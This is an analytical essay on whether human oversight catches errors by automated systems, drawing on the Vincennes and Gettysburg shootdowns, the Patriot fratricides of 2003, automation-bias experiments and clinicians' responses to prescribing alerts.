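The same supervisor had checked the flight schedule when the track appeared. It listed Flight 655 for 9:50 that Sunday and nothing else from Bandar Abbas until 12:40. An aircraft leaving at 10:17 could easily have been the 9:50 running late, but the crew treated the mismatch as a sign that it was not an airliner. They made a similar mistake about the airway. Rogers believed airliners flew exactly along its centre, and this one was three to four miles off. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of his air-warfare adviser showed it as a single line, slightly out of place.

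Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and argued that the F-14 label had made no difference. Without it, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The task force required ships to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, and General George Crist of Central Command then ordered that rule changed. But the F-14 label also specified what the aircraft was, which "assumed hostile" would have left open. One officer suggested to Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and nobody pursued the matter.

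### Why the crew reported a descent

The ranges and altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing past 12,000 feet. He repeated this in every gap on the internal voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting. His first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

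Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's testimony differed from the tapes. They pointed to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The ship was already in a gun battle, and a hard turn at 30 knots had just thrown books and equipment onto the floor.

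The crew of Sides, about 18 miles away, provide a rough comparison. They followed the same aircraft and had the same warnings, but were not in the gunfight. Several saw it climbing. At least two took it for a regular flight that crews associated with pilgrims to Mecca, and one of the two remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Another witness from Sides judged the aircraft no threat and turned to something else. This supports the idea that stress and expectation mattered on Vincennes. But the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and already knew about the mistake it was explaining. Scenario fulfilment could account for almost any error that made an aircraft seem hostile, and it does not explain where the coordinator got his numbers.

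Fogarty's simpler explanation was that the coordinator may have read out the range and others took it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two figures himself. Crist noted that the reported rate of descent was 1,000 feet per mile. A range in miles, mistaken for altitude in thousands of feet, would produce exactly that rate, since it falls by one with each mile the aircraft flies toward the ship. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away.

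A study at the Naval Postgraduate School attributes the misreading to a reassigned track number. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. Sides had reported the same aircraft as 4131 over the data link between the ships, and Vincennes adopted that number. At 10:21 the British destroyer Manchester used 4474 to report a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then called up the airliner by its old number would have seen data for the strike aircraft instead.

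Fogarty's timeline shows that someone called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when that jet was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. One operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles out, then descending, although the system had it at 8,400 feet and climbing. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, while the airliner was doing about 385. Both memories fit the distant jet much better. A person who saw the jet's altitude and then the airliner's could easily have concluded that one aircraft was descending.

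Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked for 4474. The timing is a more serious problem for the theory, because the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after that five-second look, before the coordinator first reported a descent. The reassigned number may therefore explain some early confusion at 20 to 25 miles, but probably not the reports that Rogers heard just before he fired.

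Some of the testimony about a descent describes the aircraft falling after the missiles had hit it. The ship's air controller supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, but according to the tapes, the aircraft passed that altitude about half a minute after it was hit.

The display made these mistakes easier. The four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles, in a list with speed, course, bearing and range. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare the current figure with one he remembered. After trying a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The disaster also led to years of Navy research on displays. The consoles did show the correct altitude throughout, however,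 and people on Vincennes had read it properly for the first six minutes.

Some of Rogers's earlier choices had weakened the checks on such a report. Before reaching the Gulf, he moved responsibility for the air picture from the usual air-warfare coordinator to a more experienced officer sitting next to him. The coordinator's post went to someone who had not finished qualifying for it. The tapes show this officer repeatedly pressing buttons that the system rejected while he tried to prepare the missiles. The more experienced officer also had to handle the ship's radio communication with the task force. Fogarty concluded that this made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently, and Crist concluded that the arrangement removed a double check.

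Rogers had also taken the ship north at high speed towards the gunboats. By the time he fired, Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters and a mile from the centre line of the airway, so an airliner on its normal route would fly almost straight towards it. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly against the boats, but the chase put the ship under the flight path and took up most of Rogers's attention.

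Several of these explanations probably apply together. Confusing range with altitude best explains the falling numbers. The crew found those numbers believable because they expected an attack, and the display and the reorganised watch made it less likely that anyone would correct the mistake.

### What the captain could have refused

Rogers was reviewing a recommendation to shoot down Flight 655 that came from his adviser, not from Aegis. The adviser had based it on what other people told him about the system's data. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

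Rogers was free to refuse a recommendation to fire, and he had already done so once. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers declined because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Between that decision and the launch, less than two minutes later, the aircraft came closer and people told him it was descending.

Fogarty's two superiors disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought the report might have been "pivotal". Crist's argument is stronger, because Rogers had heard most of the other evidence when the aircraft was 20 miles away and had held fire. But Rogers was also under more pressure to act as the aircraft got closer. His missiles became less reliable inside ten miles, and an Iranian aircraft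 with Maverick missiles could already have fired at him.

Most of the other evidence would have looked much the same for an airliner. An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas on that airway would head towards the ship, and it would not answer the warnings if its pilot was not listening. The ship detected no radar from the aircraft, but that also meant little, because Fogarty found that the angle of an airliner's nose in a climb could hide its weather radar. Evidence that is about equally likely whether the target is a fighter or an airliner should hardly change anyone's mind. Altitude was more useful, and Fogarty called it one of the best indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

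Rogers's adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. At 385 knots the aircraft covered a mile in a little over nine seconds, so it would have come about a mile closer in the time it took Rogers to ask for the figure and the adviser to read it out. The adviser did not look at the figure, and testified that he trusted the people giving him the reports and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers did not ask for it and, by his own account, relied on his confidence in the adviser.

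Crowe defends both men by saying, correctly, that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle. But he also recommended that an air-warfare officer confirm any important report that changes the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire, which that morning would have meant confirming only one number.

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". So human judgement added an error to correct machine data. But Vincennes would not necessarily have been safer with no one in charge. The system tracked where the aircraft was and which way it was moving, but could not tell that it was an airliner. Under a rule that treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, the system might also have fired in an automatic setting, perhaps sooner. Human judgement also led some people on both ships to suspect that the aircraft was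 an airliner.

### Friendly jets over the Red Sea

Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The group shot down two real anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

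Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Commanders had switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors. People on the cruiser later believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, but several F/A-18s were still returning to the carrier. Two of them appeared on Gettysburg's system as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first for a Houthi cruise missile.

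Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s. The first jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them, ejected just in time and survived. The second pilot tried to outrun the other missile, which burned out and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

IFF and Link 16, the network on which American ships and aircraft share their positions, should both have identified the jets. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, such as showing out-of-date replies. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

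Several sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed, but nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Those on duty did not know that it was not working at the time, so they misjudged how much they could infer from the lack of a friendly reply. Suppose that a working IFF set gets an answer from 98 per cent of friendly jets and from no enemy missiles. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the set is broken and gets no answers at all, silence is equally likely from both and cannot help the crew tell them apart, yet it looks the same on the screen as it does when the set is working.

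This is close to a shared-data error, the kind reviewer D could not catch. A careful officer who checked the "unknown" label against the IFF display would have found that the two agreed. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem behind the fault was "across the board", so displays on ships other than Gettysburg might have been wrong in the same way.

The investigators concluded that the mistake was avoidable despite the bad data. They found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of it. The investigators also held that he could have understood and allowed for the faulty equipment and weak training. They faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the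 ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025.

Some people outside the cruiser noticed the mistake. At 11:25 p.m. Zulu time (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), the strike group's lawyer saw friendly "blue tracks" where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to TWZ, others' calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

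Five minutes was far too long, because both missiles left the ship within about a minute of each other and only an immediate order could have stopped the second. The power to halt an attack is of little use to people outside the ship if they must first agree on what is happening.

The crew also had little practice working with the strike group they were protecting. Gettysburg had operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting and took no part in planning that night's mission. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this among the causes, along with "lack of forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates failing to speak up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. Someone who knew the flight plan well could have doubted the display without knowing that the IFF was broken.

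### Good data and bad data

The two investigations also judged the captains by different tests. In 1988 Crowe defended Rogers's decision by citing "what was in his mind at the time", and by that test it was reasonable. The Gettysburg investigators asked what the captain could have known. By their test, Rogers's decision looks much worse, because the correct altitude was on his adviser's console. Their test is also better for judging whether a human check works, because a check limited to what the captain already believes cannot correct him.

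Neither case shows how often such crews are right. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988. American ships challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the disaster, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Without reconstructions of these routine encounters, the records cannot show how well a crew told threatening aircraft from harmless ones.

The Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents make it hard to accept any general advice about how far to trust the machine. Advice to rely on the system's data rather than on what people say might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made things worse on Gettysburg. Advice to be suspicious of the display would have been good on Gettysburg but useless on Vincennes, where the display was right. Rogers instead needed to know that the altitude he was hearing differed from the one on the console, and Gettysburg's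 captain needed to know that his IFF was not working that night.

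## Deferring to a wrong classification on Patriot batteries

Aegis left the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg to identify their targets, whereas Patriot's computer classified targets for its crews. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it classified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and both times the supervising soldiers believed the classification. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The two cases test another condition for an effective veto, the reviewer's independence from the machine.

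### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a night mission over Iraq. It was following the published speeds and heights for the return and had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

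The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. Patriot classified targets as anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The jet did not answer an IFF query, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

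The unanswered query could not independently confirm the computer's classification of the track, because the computer had already used the missing reply to make it. This is a nearly pure example of a shared-data error. The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the set before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode called Mode 1, which the battery could not check because it had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a Mode 1 query would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

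Better information was available outside the shelter, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found the same weakness across the theatre. Patriot, Aegis and the radar planes did not reliably share or match their tracks, and a battery could be "very much alone".

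Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The British board puts it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the whole approach and the last part of it. The crew could have made a quick call to the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

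The crew might not have needed the call. According to the British board of inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had delayed firing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board describes the wartime operating protocol as "largely automatic", whereas in the British account the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. Under either description, the crew had a chance to prevent the launch.

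### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two Patriot interceptors killed him near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's official explanation. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what appeared to be a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile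 was real, and the command centre ordered two launches.

Hawley gives a different account, in which the radars picked up a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead.

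The two versions may describe the same order, because Hawley himself calls it "tantamount to an order to engage". They differ more seriously on what the crews saw. Hawley's version explains how several crews could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not. The physicist Theodore Postol offered a similar theory in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Batteries stood so close together that one might pick up another's radar signals, producing false targets that the computers then matched to real aircraft nearby.

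If interference was the cause, the agreement between the batteries added little evidence that the missile was real. Suppose a missile report is ten times as likely when there is a missile as when there is none. Three reports with unrelated causes of error would multiply the odds of a real missile by 1,000, but three produced by the same interference would multiply them by only ten, as a single report would. The operators could not easily tell whether the reports shared a cause.

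The standby arrangement also shows how a sensible-looking veto can fail. Commanders had made an automatic system require human consent, but the order that gave consent sounded like an order to prepare. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the order gave consent or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

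### How operators became supervisors

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 to explain what had gone wrong. Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation" and the rate of fratricide, the military term for killing one's own side. Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

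Eleven engagements are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If each carried the same independent risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The rate also covers only engagements that ended in a launch. It leaves out any false tracks that crews rejected, so it cannot be used to work out how well crews told false tracks from real ones.

Hawley's explanation begins long before the war, when engineers automated more of Patriot and the crew's work changed from operating the system to supervising it. Nobody worked out which tasks this left for people, whether people could do them, or how to prepare them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe the resulting "Catch-22". Designers automate a task because they think a machine can do it better, then leave a person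 to notice when the machine is wrong. That person now gets less practice at the task and must stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens.

The Army then made the supervisor's job harder. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army believed that Patriot had performed very well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and after the war it cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Instructors drilled soldiers in set routines and marked how well they completed them. A crew could become fast and accurate at the routine for engaging a missile without practising how to recognise that a track was not a missile. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

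Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience developers and commanders thought they had met the requirement by putting "a warm body" at the console. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco define positive human control more strictly, as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that results from conscious problem solving instead of uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation.

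Hawley had set out much of this explanation in an unpublished paper in 1992, so it was not purely hindsight. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. His diagnosis still does not fully explain the Tornado shootdown. A thoroughly trained crew would have had the same silent IFF and missing equipment. It might have waited, called the neighbouring battery or wondered why the supposed missile was on the return route to an allied base. Such training makes a crew look for independent evidence, but someone else still has to supply it.

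### What the Army changed

The Air Force responded first to the F/A-18 shooting, by taking away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This ended the fratricides by effectively taking Patriot out of action. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, and the arrangement did no harm only because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

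The Army was more selective in its own reforms. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight before a launch and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. The Army also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion level, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that "two people inside a van" should run an engagement.

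Hawley, an evaluator in a 2006 test of the new centre and its software, reports that fratricides and the conditions behind them were still far too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that its training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software. By 2017 training was little longer, soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient, and the old mistakes returned whenever a test departed from its script. Hawley had argued for longer training for years, so he was not a neutral judge of how much was enough, but the Army's evaluators and the Defense Science Board had also found the training inadequate.

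Some other proposals dealt with independence more directly. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF, which was known from exercises to perform poorly, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British wanted every aircraft to confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every way the set could fail. With a warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to use the existing procedures for flying without IFF, which could not help a crew unaware of the fault.

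### Do people defer without being told to?

The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system, so their conduct is not evidence of how people treat military software without such encouragement. Several experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. Participants made a choice, heard a robot's opinion, and chose again. The researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. According to UC Merced, where Holbrook works, first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after the robot's unreliable advice, final choices were right only about 50 per cent of the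 time, no better than chance. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. Both experiments compared one robot with another, so they do not show whether people would have resisted equally bad advice from a human.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. The fieldwork dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the results are now mainly a historical baseline.

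Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then offered an identification, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could switch. Some participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, others that testing was still under way. Both cadets and the public switched most often for a well-tested algorithm and least often for a human analyst still in training. Overall, cadets switched in 14 per cent of cases and the public in 23 per cent.

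When there are two possible answers and the advice is right half the time, the adviser and the participant disagree in about half of cases, however skilled the participant is. If people switched answers only after a disagreement, the cadets switched in roughly 28 per cent of disagreements and the public in 46 per cent.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the lower figure as a sign that cadets trust AI more appropriately, but it may also reflect skill. In the practice rounds cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing risks little by accepting advice, especially from a source described as well tested. An overall switching rate, like an overall veto rate, also doesn't separate decisions that corrected a mistake from decisions that caused one. Cadets are not yet officers, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is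 "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The largest experimental study of military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 members of the Israeli military. The abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study, but is right that many writers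 on military AI have assumed automation bias without testing for it.

The Israeli result rules out less than it seems to, because it compares trust in software with trust in people. A soldier who approved nearly everything from both would show no automation bias. General reluctance is also not an effective veto, as reviewer B's random refusals showed.

Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the crew of the Vincennes had no correct identification of an airliner to reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the crew did reject one, and they cite the incident as a case where aversion to automation killed people.

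Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. Holbrook's participants and the cadets had to say what an unclear image showed, and a person who cannot tell has reason to accept help. The Israeli participants had to decide whether a strike was acceptable given the likely civilian deaths. That is partly a moral question, and people may not think software has any authority on it. If so, a Patriot crew, which has to identify an object, is more at risk of deferring than a commander weighing civilian harm. There are too few studies to be confident of this. Work published by the Australian Army Research Centre also complicates this explanation, because participants in realistic simulations of lethal decisions may have given an AI aid's data no weight.

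### Trusting a system that is usually right

A defender of the Patriot crews could reply that they were right to trust the system. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly stopped every one, and none did any damage. Commanders also feared chemical warheads. Refusing all eleven engagements, nine correct and two wrong, would have been better only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. So the record doesn't support a general policy of distrust.

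How reliable the system was, though, depends on what one divides the errors by.

| Measured against | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All coalition flights | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |
| All US Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 of 1 | 100% |

A Patriot crew has to decide only when the computer reports a missile, so it needs to know how often those reports are wrong, not how often friendly aircraft pass safely. Friendly flights outnumbered the missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile reports alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. Crews, like everyone else, saw thousands of friendly aircraft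 pass safely, which made it easy to overlook this risk and conclude that the system hardly ever made mistakes.

The table also suggests that crews should not have trusted every label equally. A single engagement proves little about how reliable the anti-radiation missile label was, but its criteria were known to be broad and had no record of success in the war. A crew trained to trust "the system" would have trusted that label because of the system's good record on ballistic missiles, even though identifying an anti-radiation missile was a different judgement.

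Crews could not easily have corrected this through experience. Some 60 batteries made two mistaken launches between them in 30 days, so most crews could serve through the whole campaign without firing at a friendly aircraft, and their trust would seem justified. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore supervise a more accurate computer less attentively.

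A more accurate computer can be the safer choice even if its reviewer stops catching errors. Reviewer C let through 40 wrong recommendations in 1,000. Suppose a better computer makes only ten errors in 1,000, and C grows so used to its being right that C catches none of them. Ten wrong actions then go ahead instead of 40. The force has good reason to prefer the new system, but it can no longer truthfully cite C's approval as a protection against those ten errors.

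## Clinical alerts overridden by habit

The Patriot crews of 2003 relied on a computer's incorrect output. Doctors, by contrast, tend to dismiss most warnings from prescribing software, but frequently rejecting a machine's advice is not the same as having control over it.

When a doctor enters an order, the software uses a database of rules to check the drug and dose against the patient's age, allergies, kidney function and other medicines. It shows a warning if a rule matches. A passive alert is a line of text beside the order, and the doctor can ignore it. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that halts work until the doctor changes the order, cancels it or overrides the alert. Some systems also prompt the doctor for a reason.

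Here the software recommends stopping or changing the clinician's order, so overriding an alert means rejecting the software's advice. Discrimination is the override rate on irrelevant alerts minus the override rate on valid ones.

### What the override counts leave out

The best-known numbers come from two large older studies. One followed medication alerts for three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3 per cent of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60 per cent of overrides appropriate. In the other, outpatient clinicians received 157,483 alerts on about two million orders and overrode 82,889 alerts, or 52.6 per cent. Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides against patients' charts and judged about half appropriate.

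Recent override rates depend heavily on the type of alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of warnings about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 per cent, and attributes habitual overriding to false alarms.

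The override rates in the outpatient study strongly hint at habit. Clinicians overrode alerts about kidney function and allergies at almost the same rate, 78 and 77 per cent, much as reviewer B would. Yet reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

Discrimination can't be calculated from either study, because the reviewers judged only the alerts that clinicians overrode. The inpatient figures imply that, out of 1,000 alerts, about 440 were overridden appropriately, 293 were overridden inappropriately and 267 were accepted. The calculation would also require knowing how many of those 267 were rightly accepted, which nobody assessed.

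| If the 267 accepted alerts were | Irrelevant alerts overridden | Valid alerts overridden | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid | 440 of 440 | 293 of 560 | 48 points |
| 60% irrelevant | 440 of 600 | 293 of 400 | 0 points |
| All irrelevant | 440 of 707 | 293 of 293 | −38 points |

The same override count therefore fits a fairly good reviewer, a random one and one who does harm.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, Park and colleagues (2022) report that a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records behind 382 passive alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The reviewers considered only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient.

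The computer log recorded 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as heeded. By that count, doctors overrode 50 per cent of the valid alerts and 53 per cent of the irrelevant ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. But in at least 155 of the 182 cases recorded as heeded, the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. Once the team counted those cases as overrides, doctors had overridden 15 of the 28 valid alerts (54 per cent) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96 per cent). With a gap of about 42 percentage points, the doctors were far more selective than they appeared in the log, although they still overrode more than half of the valid alerts.

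The team judged 353 of the 382 responses appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 354 times. The real doctors were about as accurate, but they acted on 13 valid warnings and also wrongly followed eight irrelevant ones. Whether that was better than overriding every alert depends on how much worse a missed warning is than an unnecessary change of prescription.

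These figures are rough. With 28 valid alerts, the true share overridden could plausibly lie between 36 and 70 per cent. Park and colleagues also chose alerts that doctors often overrode, left out drug interactions, and reported only moderate agreement between their raters on which alerts were relevant. Still, their method includes a judgement of the accepted cases as well as the refused ones, which a military log of approvals lacks.

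*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed clinicians' responses to 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Clinicians closed 67 per cent of inpatient alerts and 39 per cent of outpatient alerts in under three seconds, or about 60 per cent overall. The paper suggests that clinicians often acted by reflex when they closed an alert in under two seconds. It did not check whether quick responses were worse, so some clinicians may have recognised a familiar message and dismissed it correctly.

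The typical clinician at Duke saw only 12 of these alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, so workload is a poor explanation for the quick dismissals, at least for most staff. The study gives more weight to interruption and to how many of the messages concerned paperwork. The exception was the busiest 5 per cent of clinicians, who saw 41 per cent of all alerts.

### What changed clinicians' behaviour

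The obvious remedy is to cut the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent, and acceptance improved.

The acceptance rate can rise without doctors paying more attention. Suppose the centre removed only insignificant alerts, leaving four significant and eight insignificant ones per admission. If doctors still accepted half of the significant alerts and 4 per cent of the others, the acceptance rate would rise from about 8 to 19 per cent. The redesign would still be worthwhile because it would spare doctors 36 useless interruptions per admission.

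Labelling alerts by risk may do little on its own, though it also seems sensible. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied more than 16,000 drug-interaction alerts in a newly installed system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96 per cent of all the alerts and 87 per cent of those marked high priority. Reviewers judged only 0.5 per cent of the high-priority overrides appropriate.

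Clinicians have overridden alerts less often when the alerts were based on facts about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning shown when a genetic test finds that the patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode it 37 per cent of the time, with no clear rise between 2020 and 2024. They responded somewhat to the degree of risk, overriding 30 per cent of alerts for the slowest metabolisers and 39 per cent for intermediate ones. Previous use mattered much more. Clinicians overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4 per cent for those who had not. They may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug, or may just have been renewing a prescription.

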